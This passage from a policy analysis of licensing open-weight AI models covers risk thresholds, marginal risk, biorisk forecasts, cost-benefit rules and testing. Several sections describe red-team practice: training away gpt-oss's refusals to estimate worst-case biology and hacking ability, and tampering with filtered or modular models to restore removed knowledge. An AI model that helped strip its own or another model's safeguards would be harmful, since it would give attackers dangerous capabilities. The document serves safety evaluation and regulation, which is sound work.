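The capability threshold should also be lower for an open-weight model than for a hosted one. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, by the social enterprise Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, explains that publication gives the model to every kind of user at once. A professional team can remove the safeguards and repost the model for people who could not have removed them themselves. The framework also considers society's defences, so a capability that is too dangerous to release one year might be acceptable later, once hospitals and software companies have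 prepared for it.

### From a test result to a yearly probability

Translating a risk threshold into a capability threshold takes three steps. Regulators first decide how much risk is acceptable, including which harms count and over what period. They then map how a model's abilities could lead to those harms. Finally, they find the level of ability at which the estimated risk would exceed the limit. The choice of period matters because a biological weapon can take several years to develop, so a twelve-month window, though convenient, would miss it.

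*Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) examines one case, in which a lone attacker or very small group engineers a virus that starts an epidemic. To meet the capability threshold, AI must increase by 10 percentage points the share of science and engineering graduates who can synthesise a virus as complex as influenza, as measured in a randomised trial. It must also help to produce attack plans that an expert panel rates as satisfactory.

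Righetti then multiplies a chain of estimates:

- how many people there are with various levels of training
- what share of them could make the virus
- what share the authorities would stop
- what share would try in a given year
- how likely an attack is to grow into an epidemic
- how many people the epidemic would kill

Crossing the threshold raises the share of graduates who could make the virus from about 1% to 11%. With smaller changes for other groups, the number of people who could make it grows from about 89,000 to 981,000. Very few of them would ever try, but the yearly probability of an epidemic still rises from 0.15% to 1.0%, which adds about 12,000 expected deaths a year, or roughly $100 billion in damage.

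These estimates are very uncertain. Righetti's 90% range for the higher figure runs from 0.15% to 13%. Six subject experts and five forecasters who reviewed the work gave lower central estimates, rising from 0.1% to 0.6%. If the law refused licences above a 0.8% risk, the same test result would lead to refusal under Righetti's estimate and approval under the reviewers'. The calculation is still useful because it shows officials which assumption they disagree about.

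### Marginal risk in six steps

These figures describe the world with and without an ability, but a licensing office needs to know what a particular release would change. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) sets out six steps for estimating this marginal risk. Its analysis of fake sexual images of real people shows how the steps work.

1. Identify the threat, including who would carry it out and with what resources. Here the offenders are mostly individuals and online groups, who target people they know or public figures.
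2. Estimate the risk that exists without open models. People had long made such images with Photoshop, and users of one automated service on Telegram had produced more than 100,000.
3. List the existing defences. Social media platforms can remove the images, and a charity coordinates removals across several of them.
4. Look for evidence of what open models add. Users can fine-tune them to depict a specific person, after which people with no skill can produce the images. This had already harmed real victims.
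5. Consider how easily society could defend itself against the addition. The models run on ordinary laptops, so stopping their spread is not feasible, but authorities can act against versions made for this purpose and against distribution of the images.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions. Even if future models have robust safeguards, offenders will still have the old ones.

Kapoor and colleagues concluded that open models added considerable risk in this case. They judged the added risk from automated searches for software flaws to be low, because attackers already had tools for the job, defenders could use the same models, and no criminals were known to have used open models successfully for this purpose. They also reviewed seven earlier studies of misuse and found that six had skipped or only partly completed some of the steps, so those studies could not show on their own that open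 models added risk.

The finding on software flaws was reasonable in February 2024 but is now out of date, because both open and closed models have become far better at hacking. An estimate of marginal risk therefore needs an expiry date. The framework also leaves out the benefits of release and any dangers nobody has thought of yet, so it can inform a licensing decision but can't settle it alone.

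Later work has quantified how much risk language models add. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) first estimates the risk without the models, using historical frequencies, case studies and expert review, and then calculates the increase. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) does the same for particular crimes, such as a ransomware attack on a small company. The method works less well where AI creates a new danger, such as a system that escapes human control, because there is no earlier rate to start from.

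Regulators should state the increase in percentage points or expected deaths, not as a proportion. As Koessler and colleagues point out, a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks.

### How small increases add up

Marginal risk depends on the baseline, and each release can raise the baseline for the next. Suppose the yearly risk of a disaster is 0.3%, and a regulator approves any model that adds less than 0.1 percentage points to the risk from models already available. If a new model comes out every four months and adds 0.08 points, the regulator approves every one. After four years and twelve releases, the yearly risk is 1.26%, more than four times the original level.

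The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) warned of this pattern but also regarded marginal risk as important for keeping rules proportionate. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* finds that developers use inconsistent baselines. Some compare a model with a world without modern AI, while others compare it with the most dangerous models already available.

Company policies show how the second comparison can go wrong. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) found that at least six of the thirteen organisations with published safety frameworks took competitors' models into account. As of October 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI both allowed themselves to reduce safeguards if a rival released a similarly capable model with weaker ones, though OpenAI promised to remain more protective than the rival. Meta's most serious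 category applied only if a model would "uniquely enable" an attack. Read literally, this wording would exclude two equally dangerous models from the category, since neither would be unique.

Williams and colleagues note that a company can rarely verify how capable a rival's model is or how well its safeguards work. Even an accurate comparison may mislead, because more users mean more accidents and an attacker can combine two models that are individually less useful. They add that an airline could hardly persuade its regulator to relax safety measures by pointing out that a competitor had killed more passengers.

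When OpenAI released its open-weight model gpt-oss in 2025, it used a comparison of this kind to conclude that the model was not substantially more dangerous than existing models. Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* calls that standard "a moving target". DeepSeek and Alibaba released open models of similar ability within weeks, without comparable evaluations. As *Beyond the Binary* observes, one company can freely publish a model that another would consider too dangerous to release.

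European transport regulation keeps risk from creeping upwards through a principle called GAMAB, which requires a new system to be at least as safe overall as the best existing one. But if regulators applied it strictly to open-weight models, it would block nearly every model that was better than its predecessors at biology or hacking, including many whose benefits far exceeded a tiny added risk.

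A licensing office should measure risk against two baselines. The current baseline, which includes every model people can already download, shows whether refusing an application would prevent anything. A fixed baseline, such as the estimated risk at the end of 2023, shows how far the total has risen. If a model adds little to the current baseline but the total has passed an agreed limit, refusing it would be mostly symbolic. The government should then spend more on defences or lower the amount of risk that later models may add.

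It is more realistic for officials to keep a running total of risk, and review it once or twice a year, than to divide the allowed total among releases in advance. If a government accepted an increase of 0.1 percentage points a year and expected 15 covered models, an equal split would let each add less than 0.007 points, and nobody can estimate a model's risk that precisely. American rocket regulators once had a limit of 30 in a million for each of three launch hazards, but later replaced these with a combined limit of 100 in a million.

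### What forecasters expect in biology

The most detailed public estimates concern epidemics caused by people, deliberately or by accident. Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalists with strong forecasting records. They asked for the probability that such an epidemic would kill more than 100,000 people in 2028, and how that probability would change if AI gained certain abilities.

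| Situation | Median expert's yearly probability |
|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.3% |
| AI matches a top team of virologists on a laboratory troubleshooting test | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to synthesise influenza | 1.25% |
| The same, with safeguards on models and screening of DNA orders | 0.4% |

The safeguards removed about nine-tenths of the increase from AI, but they came as a package. The Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the survey, asked the experts to assume that frontier models had to be proprietary and protected against jailbreaks (prompts that defeat a model's refusals), and that companies selling synthetic DNA had to check their customers and orders. The institute's summary gives no separate figure for keeping the weights closed. DNA screening may account for much of the reduction, because it works against an attacker no matter which model gave the advice. The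 survey supports doing all of these things together, but it does not show how much a licence for open weights would achieve.

Most of the experts expected these abilities to arrive between 2030 and 2040, but OpenAI's o3 model had matched the top virologists on the troubleshooting test by April 2025. Taken literally, the survey's estimates imply a yearly risk of about 1.5% from then on.

A laboratory trial later that year gave reason for doubt. The non-profit Active Site recruited 153 novices and gave them eight weeks to complete tasks involved in reconstructing a virus. Half could use only the internet, and the others could also use language models, some with their biological safeguards removed. 6.6% of the internet group completed all three core tasks, compared with 5.2% of the group with AI, a difference that was not statistically significant.

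For *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues had asked 77 forecasters and experts to predict the result. Their median forecast for the AI group was 27%, and virologists were the furthest off, with 40%. After learning the result, respondents lowered their median estimate of a major outbreak in 2028 from 0.3% to 0.2%. The initial 0.3% was no higher than the baseline from the earlier survey, even though AI had passed the virology test by then. These respondents apparently did not see the test score as the warning sign the earlier panel had expected it to be.

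The trial fits the argument in Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* that current tests miss important physical obstacles to making a weapon. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) had asked for a sound account of how AI would raise the risk and a robust way to test it. But the participants used models from the summer of 2025, which today's models far surpass. The respondents said they would raise their estimates, to a median of 0.7%, if a repeat of the trial found that 25% of participants succeeded with AI and 5% without it.

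Before the result came out, a quarter of respondents put the risk at 0.005% or less, and a quarter put it at 1% or more. These estimates differ by a factor of 200, so a tier boundary based on the median would reflect very little agreement among respondents.

### How far open models are behind

The evidence on hacking is better, because testers can give the same tasks to open and closed models. In July 2026, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) compared two Chinese open models with earlier closed ones in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* On 70 short tasks, Z.AI's GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models released four months before it, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro matched one released five months before it.

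AISI also ran the models on a simulated company network, where a complete attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as a closed model that was nearly seven months older. Overall, AISI put open models' lag behind closed ones at four to seven months, down from six to ten for most of 2025. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* had earlier estimated the lag in general ability at four to eight months.

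The open models were also much cheaper. On tasks that both models solved every time, DeepSeek-V4-Pro cost $0.28 per task and the comparable closed model cost $12.50. An attacker with a fixed budget could make about 45 times as many attempts with the open model. An open model can therefore add risk even if it is no more capable than a closed one.

The baseline should be the best open models already available, because a criminal cannot run a closed model in private. Hedlin's list of the most capable open models contains only Chinese ones, so an American or European regulator would be measuring applicants against a baseline set largely by foreign companies.

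The lag also gives defenders what AISI calls preparation time, when they can use the best closed models to find and fix weaknesses. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* makes a similar point about warnings of more extreme dangers. Officials should repeat their comparisons at least every few months, because an older one may leave out the most dangerous downloadable model.

The figure needs some caution because AISI tested only hacking and warned against drawing conclusions about other abilities. Kimi K3's weak results against the closed frontier in a later joint test by AISI and its American counterpart CAISI, reported in The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, also suggest that the lag is not stable. A law that exempted models solely for being six months behind the frontier would rely on an average from one field. AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't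 Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* does give one reason to treat such models more lightly, that the risks behind the frontier are better understood.

### When a licence is worth its cost

A simple rule can bring these estimates together. A licence is worth its cost when:

**added yearly probability × loss × share of the risk a licence prevents > compliance cost + benefits lost to delay**

Suppose the loss is $1 trillion, one of the two definitions of a major outbreak that Parry and colleagues used. Suppose also that a licence prevents only 30% of the added risk, because some people will evade it or use a foreign model, and that compliance and delay together cost $105 million. If the model adds 0.1 percentage points to the yearly probability of an outbreak, the licence prevents an expected $300 million of harm and is worth having. If the model adds 0.02 points, the expected benefit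 is only $60 million and the licence is not worth it. The licence breaks even at 0.035 points.

These inputs are illustrative, and changing any one of them can reverse the answer. Each row below changes one figure in the 0.1-point case.

| Change | Expected harm prevented | Cost | Worth it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $300 million | $105 million | Yes |
| Added probability is 0.02 points | $60 million | $105 million | No |
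| Loss is $300 billion | $90 million | $105 million | No |
| Licence prevents 10% of the risk | $100 million | $105 million | No |
| Costs are three times as high | $300 million | $315 million | No |
| Loss is $21 trillion | $6.3 billion | $105 million | Yes |

The last row uses Righetti's central estimate of 2.5 million deaths in an epidemic, valued at the amount per death implied by the $100 billion figure above. At that loss, the break-even point falls below 0.002 points. People who agree about the model may therefore disagree about licensing only because they differ on how bad the worst case would be.

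The preventable share depends on what other developers do. If someone else publishes equivalent weights five months after a refusal, the licence can prevent at most five-twelfths of the first year's added risk and none after that. The share should also include only the risk a licence would prevent beyond what lighter rules would. If compulsory testing alone would prevent 20 of the 30 percentage points, the assessment should credit the licence with only the remaining 10 and count only its extra costs.

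The timing of licensing also matters. In the survey, enabling half of non-experts to make influenza raised the yearly probability by 0.95 points. The expected benefit of licensing the first open model with that ability is $2.85 billion, which easily justifies a licence. A second model with the same ability would add almost nothing to today's baseline, so licensing it strictly wouldn't make up for having missed the first.

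Regulators elsewhere are often much stricter than this rule. For an accident that kills 1,000 people, the acceptable yearly probabilities that Koessler and colleagues cite range from one in a million down to one in 100 billion. The break-even point of 0.035% is 350 times the highest of these and applies to a far larger event. But no one can measure an AI model's contribution to one part in a million, and a regulator who insisted on it would have to refuse everything. The rule is most useful for comparing options and exposing assumptions, and should not be the only basis for the decision.

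### Four illustrative tiers

Existing proposals use tiers. The framework from Concordia AI and Z.AI has three zones. Developers may publish green-zone models with basic documentation and monitoring. Yellow-zone models need restricted or staged release, and developers suspend the release of red-zone models. Z.AI released its own GLM-5.3 in stages. Selected security partners tested it first, then more users got access through the company's servers, and Z.AI published the weights after finishing its safety evaluations. Anthropic proposed in July 2026 that all sufficiently capable models, open or closed, should undergo mandatory testing, while less capable ones from start-ups and universities should be exempt. It argued for using tests to find out whether open models add risk, instead of writing an assumption into law.

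The tiers in the table below are illustrative, and none of these sources proposes them. The boundary between testing and licensing is the break-even point of 0.035 percentage points of added risk. Refusal begins at 0.3 points, where a single model would double the experts' baseline risk of a major epidemic.

| Tier | Entry test | Duties | How a model moves down |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. No duties | The model is below the trigger, or tests find no meaningful help with a serious harm | None | Already the lowest tier |
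| 2. Notify and test | The model gives some help, but adds less than 0.035 points to the yearly risk | Notify the regulator, submit test results before release and report incidents | New tests show that the ability is absent or makes no practical difference |
| 3. Licence | The model adds between 0.035 and 0.3 points | Wait for permission, accept an outside check and release in stages | The developer removes the ability, or better defences reduce the added risk |
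| 4. Refusal | The model adds more than 0.3 points | Keep the weights private; hosted access may continue under safeguards | The developer reapplies with a changed model or new evidence about defences |

Officials would need to use capability tests as a proxy for these risk figures. Forecasters who were asked about a repeat of the laboratory trial associated a gain of 20 percentage points in novices' success with 0.4 points of added risk, which allows a rough conversion. If the relationship is linear, the refusal boundary corresponds to a gain of 15 points, which a trial with about 150 participants could probably detect. The licence boundary corresponds to a gain of less than 2 points, which would take more than 4,000 participants to detect reliably, so officials would have to rely on cheaper tests and expert judgement.

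*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025) favours a margin of safety where the evidence is this thin. The margin is easier to justify when it leads to a short wait in tier 3 than when it leads to a refusal in tier 4.

A model could also move down a tier because equally dangerous weights had become available elsewhere. This makes sense if risk is measured against today's baseline, but it would reward whichever developer released first and let the small increases described earlier accumulate. Officials could sensibly allow such a move only if the total risk above the fixed baseline stays within its limit. If they move a model up a tier after its weights are published, the government can only warn potential victims and strengthen defences.

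## Testing a model that anyone can alter

A licensing office would decide mostly on test results, but testing only the version of an open-weight model that the developer intends to publish can be badly misleading, because others can alter it. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed account so far of how a developer tested what others could make of its weights. Before OpenAI released gpt-oss in August 2025, its researchers gave the model a set of questions about the stages of creating a biological threat, and it scored 0% because it refused to answer. After they trained the refusals away and gave it further training in biology, it beat the human experts' score of about 20%.

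### What an applicant would file

OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) accepts that a rigorous assessment of an open release should cover the ways in which a malicious user could feasibly modify the model. An application for a licence might therefore include:

- test results for the model as shipped
- results of the same tests after the developer has removed the refusals
- results of a worst-case fine-tuning test, with the skills, data and budget that the testers assumed an attacker would have
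- results for the best open models already available, for comparison
- a description of any protection built into the weights, and how much tampering it withstood
- a list of dangers that the developer did not test for

Test results for the model as released still matter, since most users never alter a model and many attackers lack the skill to. But these results are weak evidence of what a capable attacker could do.

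In a worst-case fine-tuning test, evaluators choose what kind of attacker to imitate. They remove the model's refusals, train it further in a dangerous field and give it useful tools, such as a web browser, then measure what it can do. Wallace and colleagues imagined an attacker with technical expertise, relevant data and a computing budget of at least $1 million. They assumed the attacker could not train a comparable model from scratch, since one who could would not need the published weights.

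The result is always a minimum, because someone else may find a better method. The test also produces a dangerous model, which the tester has to keep secure. OpenAI did not publish its altered versions.

### The gpt-oss study

The study used gpt-oss-120b, the larger of two models, and concentrated on biology and hacking. The researchers trained it with reinforcement learning, which rewards successful answers, on the same system that OpenAI uses for its reasoning models. For biology, they trained the model on specialist questions and web browsing. For hacking, they used 264 capture-the-flag challenges, which are puzzles that require breaking into deliberately vulnerable software. They held back the professional-level challenges for the final test.

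They compared the altered model with o3, then one of OpenAI's strongest closed models. In biology, they also compared it with the Chinese open models DeepSeek R1, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking.

| Test | Altered gpt-oss compared with o3 | Compared with open models |
|---|---|---|
| Unwritten laboratory knowledge | 1 point better | About the same as Kimi K2 |
| Finding errors in laboratory protocols | Worse | Slightly better than DeepSeek R1 |
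| Long answers on biological threats | Worse | No clear difference |
| Troubleshooting experiments | Worse | Clearly better |
| Four tests run with the non-profit SecureBio, on average | About the same | 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1 |
| Professional hacking challenges | Worse | Not compared |
| Attacks on simulated networks | Both failed every task without hints | Not compared |

OpenAI based its decision to release gpt-oss on two questions. The first was whether an attacker could raise the model to "High" capability, which in biology means giving novices meaningful help to create a known threat. The company's Safety Advisory Group concluded that even robust fine-tuning had not raised it to that level. The second was whether the release would significantly advance what open models could do in biology. OpenAI found that on most tests, another open model already scored about as well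 as gpt-oss, and the company published the weights.

The study supports that decision reasonably well, but its finding that other open models were about as good is based mainly on tests of gpt-oss before the extra training. After that training, gpt-oss was generally the strongest open model in biology, though the comparison probably exaggerated its lead because OpenAI had not given competing models the same training.

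Comparing gpt-oss with o3 is also less reassuring than it sounds, because o3 had already matched top virologists on a laboratory troubleshooting test. Anyone who doubts OpenAI's judgement that o3 was below "High" also has reason to doubt its conclusion about gpt-oss.

The extra training made little difference on hacking tasks. The model had never refused them, so there were no refusals to remove, and it seldom found anything useful on the web. It mostly failed for general reasons, such as managing time badly, misusing tools or abandoning a promising approach. Wallace and colleagues tried several other techniques, none of which added more than four percentage points.

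### Filtering the training data

A developer would get better worst-case results if it could make a dangerous ability hard to restore. Protections added after training have mostly failed to do this, often breaking within a few hundred steps of fine-tuning. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) instead removed the relevant text before training, so the model never learned it.

The filter searched each document for terms associated with dangerous biology. The stricter version discarded any document with at least two such terms, which was 8% to 9% of them. In a more selective version, a small language model checked the flagged documents and kept the harmless ones. This check took less than 1% of the computing used to train the main model.

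The researchers trained several models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, with and without filtering. The filtered models knew much less about the dangerous topics and performed about as well on unrelated ones. The researchers then tried to restore the missing knowledge by fine-tuning the filtered models on biology papers. The models substantially resisted this through 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens, more than ten times as much fine-tuning as the best protections added after training could withstand.

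This is a big improvement, but from a low starting point. The fine-tuning took about 17 hours on two Nvidia H200 chips, which would cost about $100 at an assumed rental price of $3 per chip-hour. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker who could get this far could easily train for longer. They think the harder part would be obtaining good training text. They used a fairly harmless substitute for dangerous material, and its makers had spent more than $200,000 creating it and the related tests and datasets.

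Filtering also can't stop a model from using information that someone gives it. The filtered models did well when the question came with a passage containing the answer. A second protection, which disrupts the model's internal processing of harmful text, largely prevented this. But no combination of protections withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the passage. Filtering should therefore be most useful for knowledge that an attacker could not simply look up.

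A developer also has to filter training data thoroughly. OpenAI cut several biology datasets roughly in half when it trained gpt-oss, but Wallace and colleagues found no substantial effect on the model's biological ability. A licensing office should ask for evidence that a filter worked, because using one proves little by itself.

Research published in autumn 2026 has had mixed results. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) studied models that learn from protein sequences instead of ordinary text. Leaving out viral proteins made the models worse at tasks involving them without harming performance on other proteins, and the effect was stronger in larger models. *DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) combined filtering with active suppression of the unwanted knowledge during training, using medical knowledge as a stand-in for dangerous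 knowledge. A one-billion-parameter model trained this way needed over 20 times as much fine-tuning text to catch up with an unfiltered model as one trained with filtering alone.

However, Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026) re-examined the models from *Deep Ignorance* in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* and concluded that their apparent resistance may owe little to the missing information. If they are right, a model that withstood a given number of steps in one test may withstand fewer against a different attacker. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) lists evaluation under realistic tampering among the field's unsolved problems. Filtering is cheap enough to encourage, but a filtered model should still have to take the worst-case test.

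### Modular training

Filtering takes knowledge away from vaccine researchers as well as attackers. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) looked for a way to confine such knowledge to a part of the model that the developer can delete. Their paper, *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, was a collaboration between the company AE Studio and Anthropic.

One method adds a small group of extra neurons, called a module, to each layer of the model for each sensitive subject. When the model trains on a virology paper, the virology module always learns from it, but the rest of the model learns from it only some of the time. Deleting the module removes most of the model's knowledge of virology. A developer could publish the weights without that module and offer the complete model to approved laboratories through its own servers.

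In the main experiment, the researchers trained an 800-million-parameter model with modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a rare programming language. Deleting a module worked nearly as well as filtering the subject out of the training data. One training run produced five versions of the model, which would have taken five runs with filtering, so the method used about a fifth of the compute. It also worked better than filtering when half of the training data had no subject labels, and real data often lacks them.

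There is much less evidence on tampering. Roland and colleagues fine-tuned their models on about half a million tokens, roughly one six-hundredth of what O'Brien and colleagues used. They say this represents a limited adversary and expect that a determined one could recover part of the removed knowledge. Their largest model had 5 billion parameters, whereas Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion. In their summary, they add that larger models remained better at the removed subjects in absolute terms, and that they still need to work out how to train a modular model to follow instructions.

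Anthropic cited this research in July as a possible way to make open-weight models safer, but had not used the method in its production models. It is too early for a licensing office to require the method, though a developer that made it work at full scale would have a good argument for a lower risk tier.

### Government tests of Chinese models

Governments do not need a developer's cooperation to test a published model. CAISI, the US Commerce Department's testing body, downloaded GLM-5.2, ran it on its own servers, and completed its report within about a month of the model's release in June 2026. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that the model was probably the most capable open-weight model at the time. It was about as capable overall as a closed OpenAI model released six months earlier, and about as capable at hacking as an Anthropic model roughly four months older. In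 April, CAISI had put DeepSeek-V4-Pro about eight months behind the frontier in overall ability.

In tests of its safeguards, GLM-5.2's responses depended on how the testers phrased a request. It refused most openly malicious requests, but it never refused when CAISI asked it to develop working attacks on known software flaws, a task that security professionals also perform. It answered sensitive biological questions more often than the American models did.

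CAISI notes that these results measure only what someone can obtain through prompts. It did not test an altered version of any model. Its report therefore helps establish what is already available, but would not be enough for a licence application.

The joint British and American test of Kimi K3 in July found a larger gap. The leading American models averaged 76% on the ExploitBench hacking test, against 32% for Kimi K3, as Shen (2026) reported in *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*. According to The Decoder, Kimi K3's safeguards did not prevent it from helping with attacks.

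The gap did not last. In October, Moonshot AI announced a successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, which Maier's *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026) describes as the same base model with substantially more reinforcement learning. The company said it had deliberately reduced the model's ability to write working exploits before publishing the weights. Even so, UK AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) found in December that the new model did about as well as Anthropic's June model on three new simulated networks. Neither model completed the hardest network. Writing an exploit and carrying out a long attack on a network are different skills, so reducing one may leave the other largely intact.

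### How much margin to leave

The two Kimi models show how far a model's measured ability can fall short of what its weights make possible. In July, Kimi K3 was well behind the leading closed models. About three months later, further training had brought the same base model up to the level of the June frontier. The tests differed, so the exact improvement is unknown, and Moonshot AI has far more computing power and expertise than most criminals. But a licensing office that had tested Kimi K3 with only light fine-tuning would probably have underestimated it.

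A safety margin is the gap an office leaves between a model's test score and the level at which it would refuse a licence. If the developer has tested only the shipped model, no reasonable margin is enough, because gpt-oss went from zero to above expert level on one test. After a worst-case test, the margin still has to cover random variation, techniques that the testers missed and improvements after release.

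Suppose an office would refuse a model that could solve 50% of the tasks in a hacking test. It might allow 5 points for random variation, since some of OpenAI's results were uncertain by several points. It might add 4 points for missed techniques, the most that any of OpenAI's additional methods gained, and 10 points for later improvements. The total is 19 points, so only a model that scored below 31% would clearly pass. The 10 points are a guess, and the Kimi example suggests they could be too few if a well-funded laboratory might train the model further.

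A margin this wide will include some harmless models. For models that score between 31% and 50%, staged release would be more proportionate than refusal, because the office could learn more from supervised use before the weights become public.

Later improvements can make even a careful result obsolete. Wallace and colleagues used fairly simple tools and noted that more elaborate software that divides a task among several copies of a model might improve the results. Such software could help with the problems that limited gpt-oss in hacking, such as failing to keep track of time and stopping too soon. A better search tool could likewise give a filtered model the knowledge its developer had removed.

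Falling prices have a similar effect. Wallace and colleagues estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts at each professional hacking challenge to solve three-quarters of them. That many attempts would cost about $100 at the $0.28 per task that AISI recorded for DeepSeek-V4-Pro on easier tasks. An attacker on a live network would risk detection long before the 367th attempt, but someone searching downloaded software for flaws could keep trying.

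Since nobody can recall published weights, the margin has to cover at least the time the model is likely to remain an attacker's best starting point. That may be only a few months as long as stronger open models keep appearing. If licensing stopped those models, the period would be longer and the office would need a wider margin.

### The cost of a full test

The table gives rough estimates for a test covering biology and hacking. Three of them have some basis in the work above: CAISI's figure of one month for a standard evaluation, OpenAI's seven-figure budget for its imagined attacker, and the $200,000 cost of the biology, chemistry and hacking materials that O'Brien and colleagues drew on. The other estimates are assumptions.

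| Part of the test | Time | Cost | When a small developer could skip it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard tests of the shipped model | 3 to 5 weeks | $100,000 to $300,000 | If a public body runs them |
| The same tests with refusals removed | 1 to 2 weeks | $20,000 to $100,000 | Never |
| Further training in both fields | 4 to 8 weeks | $1 million to $9 million | If the model is clearly weaker than open models that have already had this test |
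| Expert questions and training data | 4 to 8 weeks, at the same time as the training | $200,000 to $500,000 | If the government supplies them |

A full test would take about two to three and a half months and cost between $1.3 million and $10 million. A laboratory trial with novices, like the eight-week one described earlier, would add at least two months. An office should ask for this trial only when the other results are close to a threshold.

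At Heim and Koessler's optimistic prices, training a model with 10^26 FLOP costs about $70 million, so the full test would add 2% to 14% to that cost. For a model trained with 10^25 FLOP, which costs about $7 million, the test might cost more than the training. An attacker's budget does not depend on the size of the company that published the model, so smaller companies' tests should not assume a poorer attacker.

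Exemptions are safer if they depend on how weak the model is. If a model without refusals performs far below open models that have already had the full test, an attacker would do better to start from one of those models. The weaker model's developer could stop after the two cheaper tests, which would take four to seven weeks and cost between $120,000 and $400,000. If a public body ran the standard tests, the developer would pay only for the version without refusals, at most about $100,000.

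A company that adapts a fully tested model could rely on the original results, unless it has added training in a dangerous field. Most small firms that work with open models do this kind of adaptation, so they could avoid nearly all the cost of testing. A start-up that trains a model specifically on virology data should not be exempt, however small the company or the model, because even a model with weak general abilities might be dangerous in that one subject.

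## Who decides, on what standard, and how fast

After testing, officials have to decide whether the developer may publish the weights. A licensing law must specify how long they can take, who has to prove what, how much danger justifies a refusal, and how a developer can appeal. In 2026 the US government began to review closed models before release without publishing any such rules. Members of Congress have since proposed some.

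### From application to appeal

A review period normally starts when the application is complete. For an open-weight model, a complete application should include results from the worst-case fine-tuning test, because the full set of tests takes two to three and a half months and officials could hardly finish it within a short deadline. Checking the results is quicker. CAISI needed about a month for its standard evaluation of GLM-5.2, so a 30-day limit would leave time to repeat the ordinary tests but not the fine-tuning, which takes four to eight weeks. Repeating both would take about 90 days.

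*Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), by the lobbying firm BGR, reports that a May draft of the president's order on AI security gave the government up to 90 days with a new model. Some industry officials wanted 14 days, and the signed order allows 30. Fourteen days would have been too short even for CAISI's ordinary tests.

The office also needs enough staff to meet its deadline. If it receives 15 applications a year, about the number Kumar and Manning expect under a trigger tied to the frontier, it will have one or two open at any time with a 30-day review and nearly four with a 90-day review. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Institute for Security and Technology, 2026) warns that a release requirement binds only to the extent that CAISI has the people and tools to keep up. It adds that, with roughly five frontier laboratories, government testers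 might be faster and more independent than a new industry of private assessors.

In doubtful cases, the result depends on who has the burden of proof. In the earlier example of a hacking test, officials would refuse a model that could solve 50% of the tasks, with a safety margin of 19 points. A model that scores 40% falls within that margin, so it might or might not be safe. The developer is refused a licence if it must prove that the model is safe, but gets one if officials must prove that the model is dangerous.

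*Beyond the Binary* leans towards the first rule, since it would base decisions about openness on demonstrated safety. Applied strictly, that rule would block every release, because nobody can prove that a model will stay safe under all future fine-tuning methods. It seems fairer to require the developer to supply the evidence, and to require officials who refuse a licence to identify a specific way the model could contribute to serious harm.

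Officials also need a standard for how much danger is too much. A court can check a numerical limit, such as 0.3 percentage points of added yearly risk, even if the estimate behind it is poor. Legislators tend to prefer a verbal standard. Representative Sara Jacobs, a sponsor of the SAFE AI Act, describes an emergency power to stop models that pose "a serious and immediate danger" in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), an announcement from her office. That wording suits a hosted model, which officials can allow at first and stop later. With open weights, officials have to act before release to be useful, when the harm may still be months away and depend on how somebody alters the model. The standard for open weights therefore has to cover foreseeable harm from altered copies.

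Besides granting or refusing a licence, officials can attach conditions or allow a release in stages. Conditions work only if the developer can fulfil them before it publishes the weights. For example, it can delete a virology module or wait until software companies have repaired the flaws the model found. A requirement to monitor users or cut off criminals would be useless.

A developer whose application fails needs written reasons, both to improve the model and to challenge the decision. Some of those reasons will have to stay secret, since a detailed account of how a model helps someone make a weapon would be dangerous. Officials could publish a summary and give the full version to the developer and the court.

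Appeals have to be fast. If open models trail closed ones by only four to seven months, few people will still want a model whose developer wins permission to publish it after a year. Appeals against a grant have to come before publication, because no court can undo a release. A short wait between the grant and publication, perhaps ten working days, would give another agency time to ask a judge to intervene.

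### If the deadline passes without a decision

The law must also set out whether an applicant may proceed or must keep waiting if the office misses its deadline. American drug regulation uses both rules. A company may begin a human trial 30 days after filing its plan unless the Food and Drug Administration objects, but it cannot sell the drug until the agency approves it.

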